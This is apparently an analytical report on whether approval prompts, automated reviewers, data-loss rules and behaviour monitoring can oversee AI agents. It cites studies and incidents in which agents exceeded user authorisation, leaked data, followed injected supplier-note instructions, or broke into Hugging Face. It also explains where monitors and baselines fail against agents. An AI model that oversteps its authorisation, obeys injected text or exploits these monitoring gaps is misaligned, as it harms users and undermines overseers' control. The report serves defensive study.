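A reviewer who works six hours a day can spend two minutes on each of 180 requests. If 3,600 requests arrive in a day, the reviewer has only six seconds for each, and the organisation would need 20 reviewers to keep giving every request two minutes.

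Approval queues used to stay short because people made requests slowly, just as journals received fewer submissions when papers took more effort to write. An agent working at the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, one action every 22 seconds, would produce about 3,900 requests in 24 hours if every action needed approval. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which would come to 2,160 clicks in six hours.

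Six seconds is too short for a considered decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people took a median of 16 seconds to answer a bare prompt. They took 33 to 39 seconds when the prompt contained enough information for them to do noticeably better. At 39 seconds per request, a reviewer working without breaks could handle about 550 requests in six hours.

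These averages are optimistic because requests arrive in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and varying review times, the average wait before a review begins is s × ρ/(1 − ρ), where s is the average review time and ρ is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. With one-minute reviews, a request waits one minute on average if the reviewer is busy half the time, nine minutes at 90% and 19 minutes at 95%. If requests arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, the queue grows until the reviewer reads faster or somebody removes the check. Keeping reviewers constantly busy is therefore likely to cause long waits.

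### From ignored warnings to ignored prompts

Habituation is the decline in people's response to a signal that keeps arriving without consequence. Hossain and colleagues trace the problem through earlier software. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept consent boxes that resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. More encouragingly, Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study found that the effect of a browser warning depends strongly on its design.

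Developers describe the same habit with coding agents. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people seldom notice their attention fading.

Developers who carefully review the code their agents write do not seem to be much more careful about approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% did so. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the command, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished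 code.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, so the result is not good evidence that awareness makes people careless. But it suggests that training based on stories of past incidents will achieve little. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were more careful about several types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

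*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts weak user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. One prompt asked for permission to run a setup script, which looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. The paper covers only cases where damage occurred, so it can't show how often prompts prevented it.

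### What acceptance rates show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026). *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports a figure of 97%.

These figures don't prove that nobody reads the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Automated reviewers don't get bored, yet OpenAI reported that the one for its coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of the requests it received in a sample of internal work. A security reviewer needs to know how often people approve dangerous requests, which the overall acceptance rate doesn't measure.

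Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some gap is natural because people disagree with plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, but it still shows that many users will read a whole proposal and push back. By June 2026, half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking the user, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

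Some of these users were supervising by watching the agent and interrupting it, rather than by approving each action. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. But The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's analysis, shows that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. This kind of supervision may suit work that is easy to undo, but it offers little protection against an action that takes effect immediately.

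### How many bad requests people catch

Finding out how often people approve something dangerous requires an experiment in which the researcher knows which requests are bad.

Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 permission requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself shows that the report contains the raw rows.

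Each group of 20 saw a different version of the prompt. With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Exact technical details reduced this to 43%, and the user's original instruction plus a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. The last version contained the same facts as the log but summed up their combined effect in one statement, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and people approved 24%. The difference between the last two versions could easily be chance, so most of the improvement came from having the information, not from how it was presented. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 92% to 86%.

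*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each and blocked 60% of the actions that overreached. Nearly nine in ten let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, so not every approval was a mistake.

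The largest experiment is Anthropic's, published in August. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests caught |
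|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | Half | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect shown | 20 | Half | 76% |
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1,053 | One per session | 14% |

People caught far fewer bad requests when there was only one to find. This fits Hossain and colleagues' warning that habituation becomes the main danger when violations are rare, as they are in most real work, but the experiments in the table differ in too many other ways to prove it. Anthropic's testers were not protecting their own code, and a professional guarding a company's database might do better. Anthropic was also comparing people with a product it wanted them to adopt.

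Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later figure may partly reflect who got that far. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, which would help distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a test that uses a fresh reviewer and ten requests will overstate how well an approval queue works late in a long session.

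### When two approvers fail

Organisations often respond to an unreliable approver by adding another. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). A third employee noticed it 90 minutes after the payment went through. Lake (2025) also reports that correcting it took several hours.

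No money left the bank. Citigroup told the Financial Times that its detective controls had found the error promptly and would also have stopped any funds from leaving. The bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year and 13 the year before, according to the newspaper's *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (2025). Accounts of the $81 trillion error describe people failing to notice a number, with no AI involved.

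A second approver helps only to the extent that the two approvers judge independently, as with two login factors. If each approver misses 10% of errors and they work independently, 1% of errors get past both. If the second instead trusts the first in eight cases out of ten and checks properly in the other two, the share rises to 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 8.2%. The organisation then pays two salaries for little more than one check, and each approver can assume that the other looked.

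Relying on staff attention was also the wrong way to prevent this error. A payment system that refused any credit above a few billion dollars would have stopped it, however tired the staff were. Citigroup drew a similar conclusion and said it would continue to eliminate manual processes and automate controls.

### Tying an approval to one action

Even an attentive person's approval can fail if the software then does something other than what that person saw. European payment law has a rule against this called dynamic linking. According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), the code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and any change to either must make the code invalid.

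Suppose a customer approves a €240 payment to a plumber. The bank's app displays the amount and the name, and the resulting code is valid only for that payment. If a fault or a thief changes the amount to €2,400 or swaps in another account, the code no longer matches and the bank refuses the payment. An ordinary login is not tied to a single action in this way.

Kodathala and colleagues extend the idea to agents. Their criterion is that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not have produced the approval and the approval names the exact action that then runs. A "yes" typed into a chat window that the agent controls fails because the agent could have produced it, and a button labelled "allow this tool for the session" fails because it doesn't name an exact action.

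Dynamic linking guarantees that the payer approved this payment, but not that the payer read the screen or that the payment was sensible. An approval linked to $81 trillion and the right customer would have been valid. The rule is also easier to apply to payments than to most of what agents do. The amount and payee describe a payment fairly well, whereas an email has recipients, wording and attachments, and an attachment has a history. In the invoice scenario, naming the exact file and recipient would not have shown that the file contained what the user had forbidden. A prompt for that action also needs to include the file's history, which Hossain and colleagues' fuller versions added.

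### Automated reviewers

Several makers of coding agents have concluded that software should review permission requests if people stop reading them. Gomes and McPeak, introducing such a feature at the coding company Cursor, argue that asking too often creates its own safety problem. *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for Codex, describes the company's version as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent still has to ask before leaving its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but a second AI agent answers.

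Claude Code's version, called auto mode, appeared in March 2026. Until then, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, Claude Code asked the user about every file write and command by default. In auto mode, it can read files and edit within the project without review. A language model checks everything else in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second reasons through the case before deciding. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August.

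The main argument for automated review is that it does not tire. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown to the 1,053 testers, and the rate was the same however long the session had lasted. In a separate analysis of real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the job.

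Critics answer that an agent and its reviewer may share blind spots. If both are versions of the same model, a misunderstanding that leads the agent to propose a harmful action may also lead the reviewer to accept it. In Claude Code, the reviewer ran on Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and users could run the agent on the same model. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, but this doesn't stop the two from making the same mistake independently.

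The 89% figure doesn't answer this objection, because the dangerous commands were planted rather than the agent's own mistakes. A smaller test from March is more relevant because it used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The reviewer missed 17% of these, compared with 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. We would expect this gap if the reviewer shared some of the agent's misjudgements, but it could also arise because the two sets contain different kinds of action. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could be from about 9% to 30%. A better test would give the same set of agent mistakes to reviewers from the agent's model family and from other families, and compare what each missed.

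In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, when a user asked to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. People make the same error when they assume that a colleague's vague request covers what they already planned to do.

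Human reviewers also tend to miss what the software misses, judging by Anthropic's August figures. The software missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands. Testers caught six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the software blocked. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share of planted commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. An inattentive person adds almost nothing to a good automated reviewer and slows everything down. A careful person might add much more, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to the production systems that customers depend on.

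One test of prompt injection, where text planted in material an agent reads acts as an instruction, gives little evidence of how well the reviewer works. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but the average success rate without a reviewer was only 0.09%, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch.

Users also lose some control. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found that the commercial products often made users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer whose decisions they could do little to inspect or adjust.

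### Asking about less

An agent's developer decides how often the agent asks for approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles for the user, from operator to observer, with approver as the fourth. They argue that a developer can choose among these roles regardless of how capable the agent is.

The simplest way to reduce the number of prompts is to let users set standing rules. Yan tested this with 35 people, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but they also blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond the task, about 40% instead of 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the actions they should have questioned.

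Part of that high approval rate is a selection effect, because anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompt, but this can't explain all of it. Of the 35 people, 31 saw a prompt for the lounge pass and 19 approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, the rate would be 54%, compared with 32% among people who were asked to approve each action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already been careful, but Yan's study was not designed to test this.

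Software can also write the rules, by treating repeated approvals as a preference. Salerno and colleagues advise against this because someone who clicks "yes" twenty times may only be tired. The software would then turn a habit formed through fatigue into a permanent permission.

Risk tiers reserve the reviewer's attention for riskier actions. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, agents can read freely and edit files in the user's own project without approval. They always need approval to submit a job. They also need it to write anywhere outside the project, partly because they could otherwise change their own permission settings. This fits what developers say they want. Nearly all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, though 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

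Tiers can greatly shorten a queue. Codex's automated reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests it reviewed, or 0.07% of all the agent's actions, so about one action in 13 needed review. At that rate, 3,600 actions produce about 280 requests, and a human reviewer would have 77 seconds for each. Their weakness is that someone has to assign them in advance, by type of action. Reading is usually in the lowest tier, yet the IT-support agent that uncovered a confidential reorganisation did it entirely by reading.

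A reviewer can check a random sample of actions. Checking one in 20 reduces the day's 3,600 actions to 180, which again leaves two minutes for each. A fault that affects 36 of the 3,600 actions then has about an 84% chance of appearing in the sample, but a single disastrous action has only a 5% chance. Sampling therefore suits repeated, reversible errors, such as wrongly labelled invoices, and is close to useless against one irreversible transfer.

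For irreversible actions, a hard prohibition is usually better than a permission prompt. Claude Code's automated reviewer should never approve certain actions, including sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. That separates the decision from routine prompts, where people are least likely to think about it. The drawback is that any rule broad enough to stop the harm will also block some legitimate work. Neither a prohibition nor a prompt at the final step can undo harm done before that step.

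| Approach | What it still needs from people | Verdict with a delegated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | Attention to every request | Fails once there are more requests than anyone can read |
| Standing rules | Decisions made in advance | Weakens: people put the decision off |
| Prompts for risky actions only | Attention to a few requests | Holds for actions that are dangerous in themselves, weakens where harmless steps add up |
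| Automated reviewer | Attention to whatever it passes on | Weakens: it does not tire, but may share the agent's mistakes |
| Random sampling | Attention to the sample | Holds for repeated, reversible errors, fails for single disasters |
| Hard prohibition | A well-chosen rule | Holds if the agent cannot change the rule or find another route |

These approaches work better in combination. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block what it can clearly recognise as forbidden and send people the cases it cannot decide. Suppose that four of the day's 3,600 requests are dangerous (an invented rate). At the error rates Anthropic published in March, an automated reviewer would flag about three of the four, along with 14 harmless ones. A person who received only those 17 or 18 requests could spend 20 minutes on each. On most days, one dangerous request would still get through unseen.

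More time alone will not make that person refuse. In another group of Yan's participants, a model handled the routine actions and passed ten to the user for approval, including all seven that went beyond the task. The 44 people in the group still approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task. The prompts described each action accurately but did not indicate that the user had never asked for it.

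## Data-loss rules and behaviour monitoring

People and agents do most of their work with an organisation's data without anyone's approval. For example, an employee can open a customer's file, copy a paragraph into an email and attach a spreadsheet. Organisations use software to monitor this activity. Data-loss prevention (DLP) uses rules to detect or block sensitive data leaving the organisation. Behaviour monitoring compares an account's activity with a behaviour baseline, a record of what the account usually does, and raises an alert when the two differ.

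### How a DLP rule decides

Microsoft's guide to Purview, its data-loss prevention product, gives the example of an email containing 95 social security numbers sent to someone outside the organisation. To catch that email, a rule has to monitor outgoing email, recognise the numbers, count them and specify what happens when it finds a match.

Data-loss rules usually start by looking for keywords and patterns. A rule about payment cards might look for 16 digits in a row and then check whether they could be a real card number. Card issuers calculate the last digit from the others, so only one random string in ten passes. The rule can also look for supporting evidence nearby, such as an expiry date. Machine learning helps to recognise material that has no fixed format. If a person or a program has already given a document a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", the rule can act on the label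 without having to recognise the content.

Data-loss rules that match patterns hardly depend on human limits, because a card number looks the same whoever sends it. *AgentRaft* (2026), a study of agents that share too much, describes a user who asks an agent to take the payment date from a transaction log and email it to an auditor. The agent sends the whole record, including the card number and security code, without any attacker involved. A tired clerk could make the same mistake, and a rule that blocks card numbers in outgoing email could stop either one.

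Labels depend more on people, because someone has to apply them and they work best when people share the labelled document itself. If an agent reads ten confidential files and writes a summary, the summary is a new document, and its protection depends on whether the software copies the label across. Employees create the same gap when they write summaries, but only as fast as they can read and write.

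The channels that data-loss rules monitor reflect how employees work. Purview covers email, USB drives, shared folders, cloud storage, chat and Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026), a paper on hiding traceable marks in documents, notes that such monitoring works best when the routes out are already known. For staff, email and USB drives were the obvious routes to watch. A delegated agent also sends data to whatever outside tools its user has connected, so a reviewer should check that those tools are monitored too.

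Volume thresholds are based on the assumption that ordinary work involves few sensitive records at a time and theft involves many. A threshold of 95 would miss the email to the auditor, which exposed one card. It would also stop an agent whose job is to send 4,000 payslips to the company's payroll provider. A rate limit set just above human speed makes both kinds of error too, but it blocks requests, whereas many DLP thresholds only raise an alert.

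"Are you sure?" warnings rely on people hesitating. When a message matches a rule, Purview can show the user a pop-up, block the message unless the user types a justification, or block it outright. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP for Copilot Customizes Data Access Messages* explains that the pop-up is meant to help users understand the problem and fix it before sending. Like the tick box in Saltzer and Schroeder's "prescript", the pop-up achieves little if an agent answers it. An agent that sends mail without opening the mail program may never trigger it.

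The warning and the block are separate, however. Microsoft's support staff explain that a pop-up sometimes fails to appear even though the rule still applies. A reviewer should therefore check whether a message stays blocked when nobody reads the warning, because if it does, the control doesn't depend on the user's hesitation.

### What a behaviour baseline assumes

Many of the detections Microsoft lists for Entra ID Protection, its service for spotting compromised accounts, rely on people having bodies and habits. The impossible travel rule checks whether a person could have travelled between the places where an account is active in the time available. London and Singapore are about 10,900 kilometres apart. If an account is active in both within 40 minutes, its owner would have had to travel at over 16,000 kilometres an hour, so somebody else is probably using it.

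That conclusion relies on one person being in one place. A thief in another country triggers the rule, whether the thief is a person or an agent. But a delegated agent can also trigger it when nothing has been stolen, for example if its user works in Manchester and the agent runs in a data centre in Virginia.

A related rule, atypical travel, learns where each new user normally signs in. The learning period ends after 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes first. A person might take a week or two to log in ten times, and by then the system has recorded logins from home, the office and perhaps places in between. An agent may log in ten times within minutes, which leaves the system with almost no location history and makes later false alarms more likely.

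Out-of-hours alerts rely on people going home and sleeping. Activity on a payroll clerk's account at three in the morning used to justify a phone call, but it becomes routine once the clerk schedules an agent to prepare reports overnight.

Alerts about mass access to files are designed for human reading speeds. Microsoft's version triggers only if the number of files is "uncommon for the user" and the files might be sensitive. Suppose a simple rule raises an alert when a day's count exceeds the average by three standard deviations, a measure of how much the count varies. An employee who opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 15, would set off the alert at anything above 85. The employee then starts using an agent every other day, which raises the count on those days to 400. The average rises to 220 and the standard deviation to 180, so the alert now needs more than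 760 files. A theft of 500 files would have set off the alert before but no longer does.

An outside agent working quickly through a stolen account may therefore be easier to spot than a human thief, as long as the account's owner works at human speed and without agents. It becomes harder to spot when the owner's agents make fast, round-the-clock activity normal. The verdicts below are based on reasoning about how the rules work.

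| Rule | Human habit it assumes | Outside agent in a stolen account | Delegated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on recognisable data at a watched exit | Almost none | Holds | Holds |
| Block based on a label | People label documents and share them whole | Holds for labelled files | Weakens unless summaries inherit the label |
| Volume threshold | Ordinary work involves few records | Holds for theft in bulk | Weakens: ordinary work may exceed it |
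| Warning that the user can override | Hesitation | Fails | Fails if the agent can answer it |
| Impossible travel | One body in one place | Holds as well as against a distant human thief | Weakens: agents in data centres cause false alarms |
| Out-of-hours alert | Sleep and office hours | Holds if the owner works only by day | Weakens: night work becomes normal |
| Unusual number of files | Reading speed | Holds for bulk access if the owner works alone | Weakens: the agent raises the baseline |

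### Nine real alerts in a thousand

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose an organisation records 100,000 events a day, such as emails sent and files opened, and 10 of them are leaks. Its software detects 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. Each day the software will raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

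If p is the share of events that are leaks, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, f matters far more to this share than d. Perfect detection would add only one true alert to the 9, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 900 false ones.

Now suppose agents multiply the harmless events by ten and the software's error rate stays the same. The 9 true alerts are now among about 10,000. A security team that can investigate 500 alerts a day, picked at random, would have found four or five of the 9 leaks each day before the increase, but would now find about one every two days.

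The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the error rate stays the same. The rate could rise, because an agent's normal activity looks unusual against a baseline built from human behaviour. Agents could also cause more leaks. If leaks rose tenfold too, just under one in a hundred alerts would still be real, but the team would have ten times as many alerts to investigate.

Two things make the problem smaller than it looks. Agents repeat themselves, so 5,000 of the false alarms might come from one scheduled task, and an analyst could dismiss them together. Purview can already group alerts by rule or by user over a period of time. Analysts can also start with events that look suspicious in more than one way, instead of picking at random. If an alert required both a sensitive pattern and unusual behaviour, and the two were independent with the error rates above, a million events would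 produce only about 108 alerts, about 8 of them true. But the two signs are often not independent, because an agent that works through thousands of customer records triggers both for the same reason.

### What the published cases show

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails that a DLP policy should have kept away from it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers raised the fault on 21 January, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was rolling out by 10 February. The fault affected labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, but apparently not in other folders.

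Accounts of the harm differ. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the fault led to privacy breaches. In a statement published in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, since users had written the emails themselves. But it doesn't fully address the problem, because companies had set the policy to keep such emails away from the AI even when the user could read them. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* points out that Microsoft has not said how many customers the fault affected.

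This was an ordinary bug. Microsoft had designed the policy for software, so it did not rely on anyone being slow or hesitant. A simple test could have found the bug. A writer at Office 365 for IT Pros ran one after Microsoft had fixed it, sending a labelled message about an invented project and then asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found something but could not disclose the contents.

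The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 involved an AI product, but the published investigations do not attribute them to an AI agent. Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one program use another without logging in each time. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that thieves used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies between 8 and 18 August. The thieves also reached email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

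Salesloft, which makes Drift, revoked the Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the company's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August. The intruder had entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and exported the text of its customer support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and found no sign of misuse.

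Stolen credentials explain this case. Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had taken the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, and Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce itself. Human habits are only a secondary factor. An employee's account that exported years of support cases in three minutes would have been far outside any baseline based on reading speed. But these tokens belonged to a program, and programs may legitimately move data in bulk. Cloudflare does not say what baseline, if any, applied to the connection. It now recommends alerts for large exports, and admits that logs of traffic between two outside services can be hard to capture.

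The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is the clearest public case of defenders catching an agent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous agent system carried out the whole intrusion, and that the company detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) dates the activity to 9–13 July and says the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and one database, among other things. OpenAI then confirmed that the models were its own (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

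OpenAI, which was running the agents in a test, seems to have noticed the activity later than their target did. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* cites a Reuters investigation in which sources said the company missed it for a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had earlier gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

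The agents got in through software flaws and used real credentials, so the intrusion does not show that an assumption about humans failed. The number of actions also makes the intrusion look like stronger evidence about bulk copying than it is. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from the database in the systems it examined, although Dubach warns that this does not prove that no data left. These accounts do not establish which alert exposed the agents, or whether a baseline built for people helped expose them.

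### Vendors' claims and independent tests

Many of the claims that DLP fails against agents come from companies that sell a replacement. In TechRadar's *Your security team doesn’t know about half its users*, the chief executive of Menlo Security writes that DLP systems assume "someone will notice when sensitive information appears in the wrong place". The article concludes that companies should enforce security in the browser, which is what Menlo sells, and reports no test of a DLP product. The claim is partly right about warnings and alerts, but wrong about a rule that blocks a card number before anyone notices it.

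Vendors' statistics often measure something other than agents getting data past data-loss prevention (DLP) rules. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but the damage can include deleted databases, which DLP isn't meant to prevent. Cyera sells both DLP and a product for controlling agents. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports a 93% rise in employees attempting to upload sensitive data to AI tools. That figure covers people rather than agents, and it includes only attempts that were detected.

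Academic papers also cite such figures, which can make them look more independent than they are. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* states that 34.8% of the data employees submit to AI tools is sensitive. The figure comes from Cyberhaven, a DLP vendor, and covers seven million workers. It may well be accurate for Cyberhaven's customers, but it depends on what the company's software classifies as sensitive, and it doesn't show how much a DLP rule would have missed.

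Independent researchers have mostly tested the agents. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly tested whether agents leak data in 12 routine tasks, such as taking on a new employee. The tasks covered five kinds of risk, including failing to recognise that a password is sensitive and failing to tell colleagues from outsiders. *AgentRaft* describes an automated way to find agents that send more data than the user intended or the task needs.

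Both help estimate how often leaks might begin, but neither measures how many a commercial DLP product would stop. A test of that would need people and agents to attempt the same leaks under the same rules, and would count the misses and false alarms for each group. Without published results from such a test, a reviewer should treat a general claim that DLP "fails" against agents as a hypothesis, and judge each rule by what it depends on.

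### Watching agents more closely than people

Defenders of monitoring reply that agents should be easier to watch than employees. An agent's log can include the instruction it received, every tool it used and every result that came back, whereas an employee's log might show that they opened a file but not why. An employee may also need dozens of systems, while an agent that reconciles invoices might need only three, so it is worth raising an alert the first time that agent tries to open a personnel file.

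A narrower baseline for agents would greatly reduce the number of false alarms in the earlier example. Suppose that agents produce 900,000 of the million daily events and that each agent has its own account. If close-fitting rules wrongly flag only 0.01% of the agents' events (an invented rate), they add 90 false alarms to the 1,000 or so from people's activity. The total is about 1,100, compared with 10,000 when people and agents share the same error rate.

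Microsoft now offers something similar in Entra, which can learn what is normal for each agent and flag it when it reaches unfamiliar resources, signs in much more often than usual, or tries to open things it has no permission for. These signs do not depend on sleep, travel or reading speed. Agents need their own signs partly because, as Microsoft notes, an agent with its own identity can obtain access without the device, location or MFA signals used to judge people.

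The reply works less well for an agent without its own identity. If the agent acts through its user's browser session, as the accountant's invoice agent does, its activity becomes part of the user's baseline. Menlo's chief executive writes that only 22% of security teams manage agents as independent identities, but gives no source for the figure. A general-purpose assistant is harder to monitor than an invoice agent because it does whatever the user asks, which could involve almost any file.

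Fuller logs help only if they are accurate. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* reports that Copilot had drawn criticism the previous September for a glitch that allowed false audit logs. Detailed logs also contain the passwords and personal details that the agent handled, so the organisation has to protect them too.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* proposes putting the checks in a separate program outside the agent. The program would intercept each of the agent's requests and allow it, remove sensitive parts, refuse it or ask the user. The agent could not change the rules, and by default it could not send data anywhere. A fixed list of approved services cannot stop an agent from sending one of them too much data, so the program would also check who is sending the data, who will receive it, and for what task. For example, medical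 details may be appropriate in a health app but not in a restaurant booking.

This design has no test results, and judging what is appropriate may require another language model, which can make mistakes. But the design can refuse a request before the data leaves. Microsoft lists all of its current detections for agents as offline, meaning the service does not calculate them in real time, so even a correct alert may arrive after the agent has finished.

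## Time to notice, decide and stop

After software raises an alert, someone has to see it, decide whether it is real and stop whatever caused it. Many controls allot time for these steps. A security team may promise to look at urgent alerts within 15 minutes and at the rest on the next working day. An on-call rota assumes that an engineer called at three in the morning can reach the system before the damage becomes serious. A 30-day deadline for installing security updates assumes that attackers need about a month to exploit a newly published flaw. A bank that holds a large payment overnight gives the customer and its own staff until morning to object.

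Organisations base most of these periods on experience with human intruders and human mistakes. Even if defenders respond as quickly as before, an AI agent may do far more harm because it gets more done in the same time.

### The harm done before a stop

A simple formula shows what a delay costs:

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

The time to detect runs from the first harmful action until a person or program flags it. The time to decide runs from that flag until someone orders a stop, and the time to halt runs from the order until the harm ends. These three times divide the duration in the earlier formula for misused accounts into parts that a defender can shorten separately.

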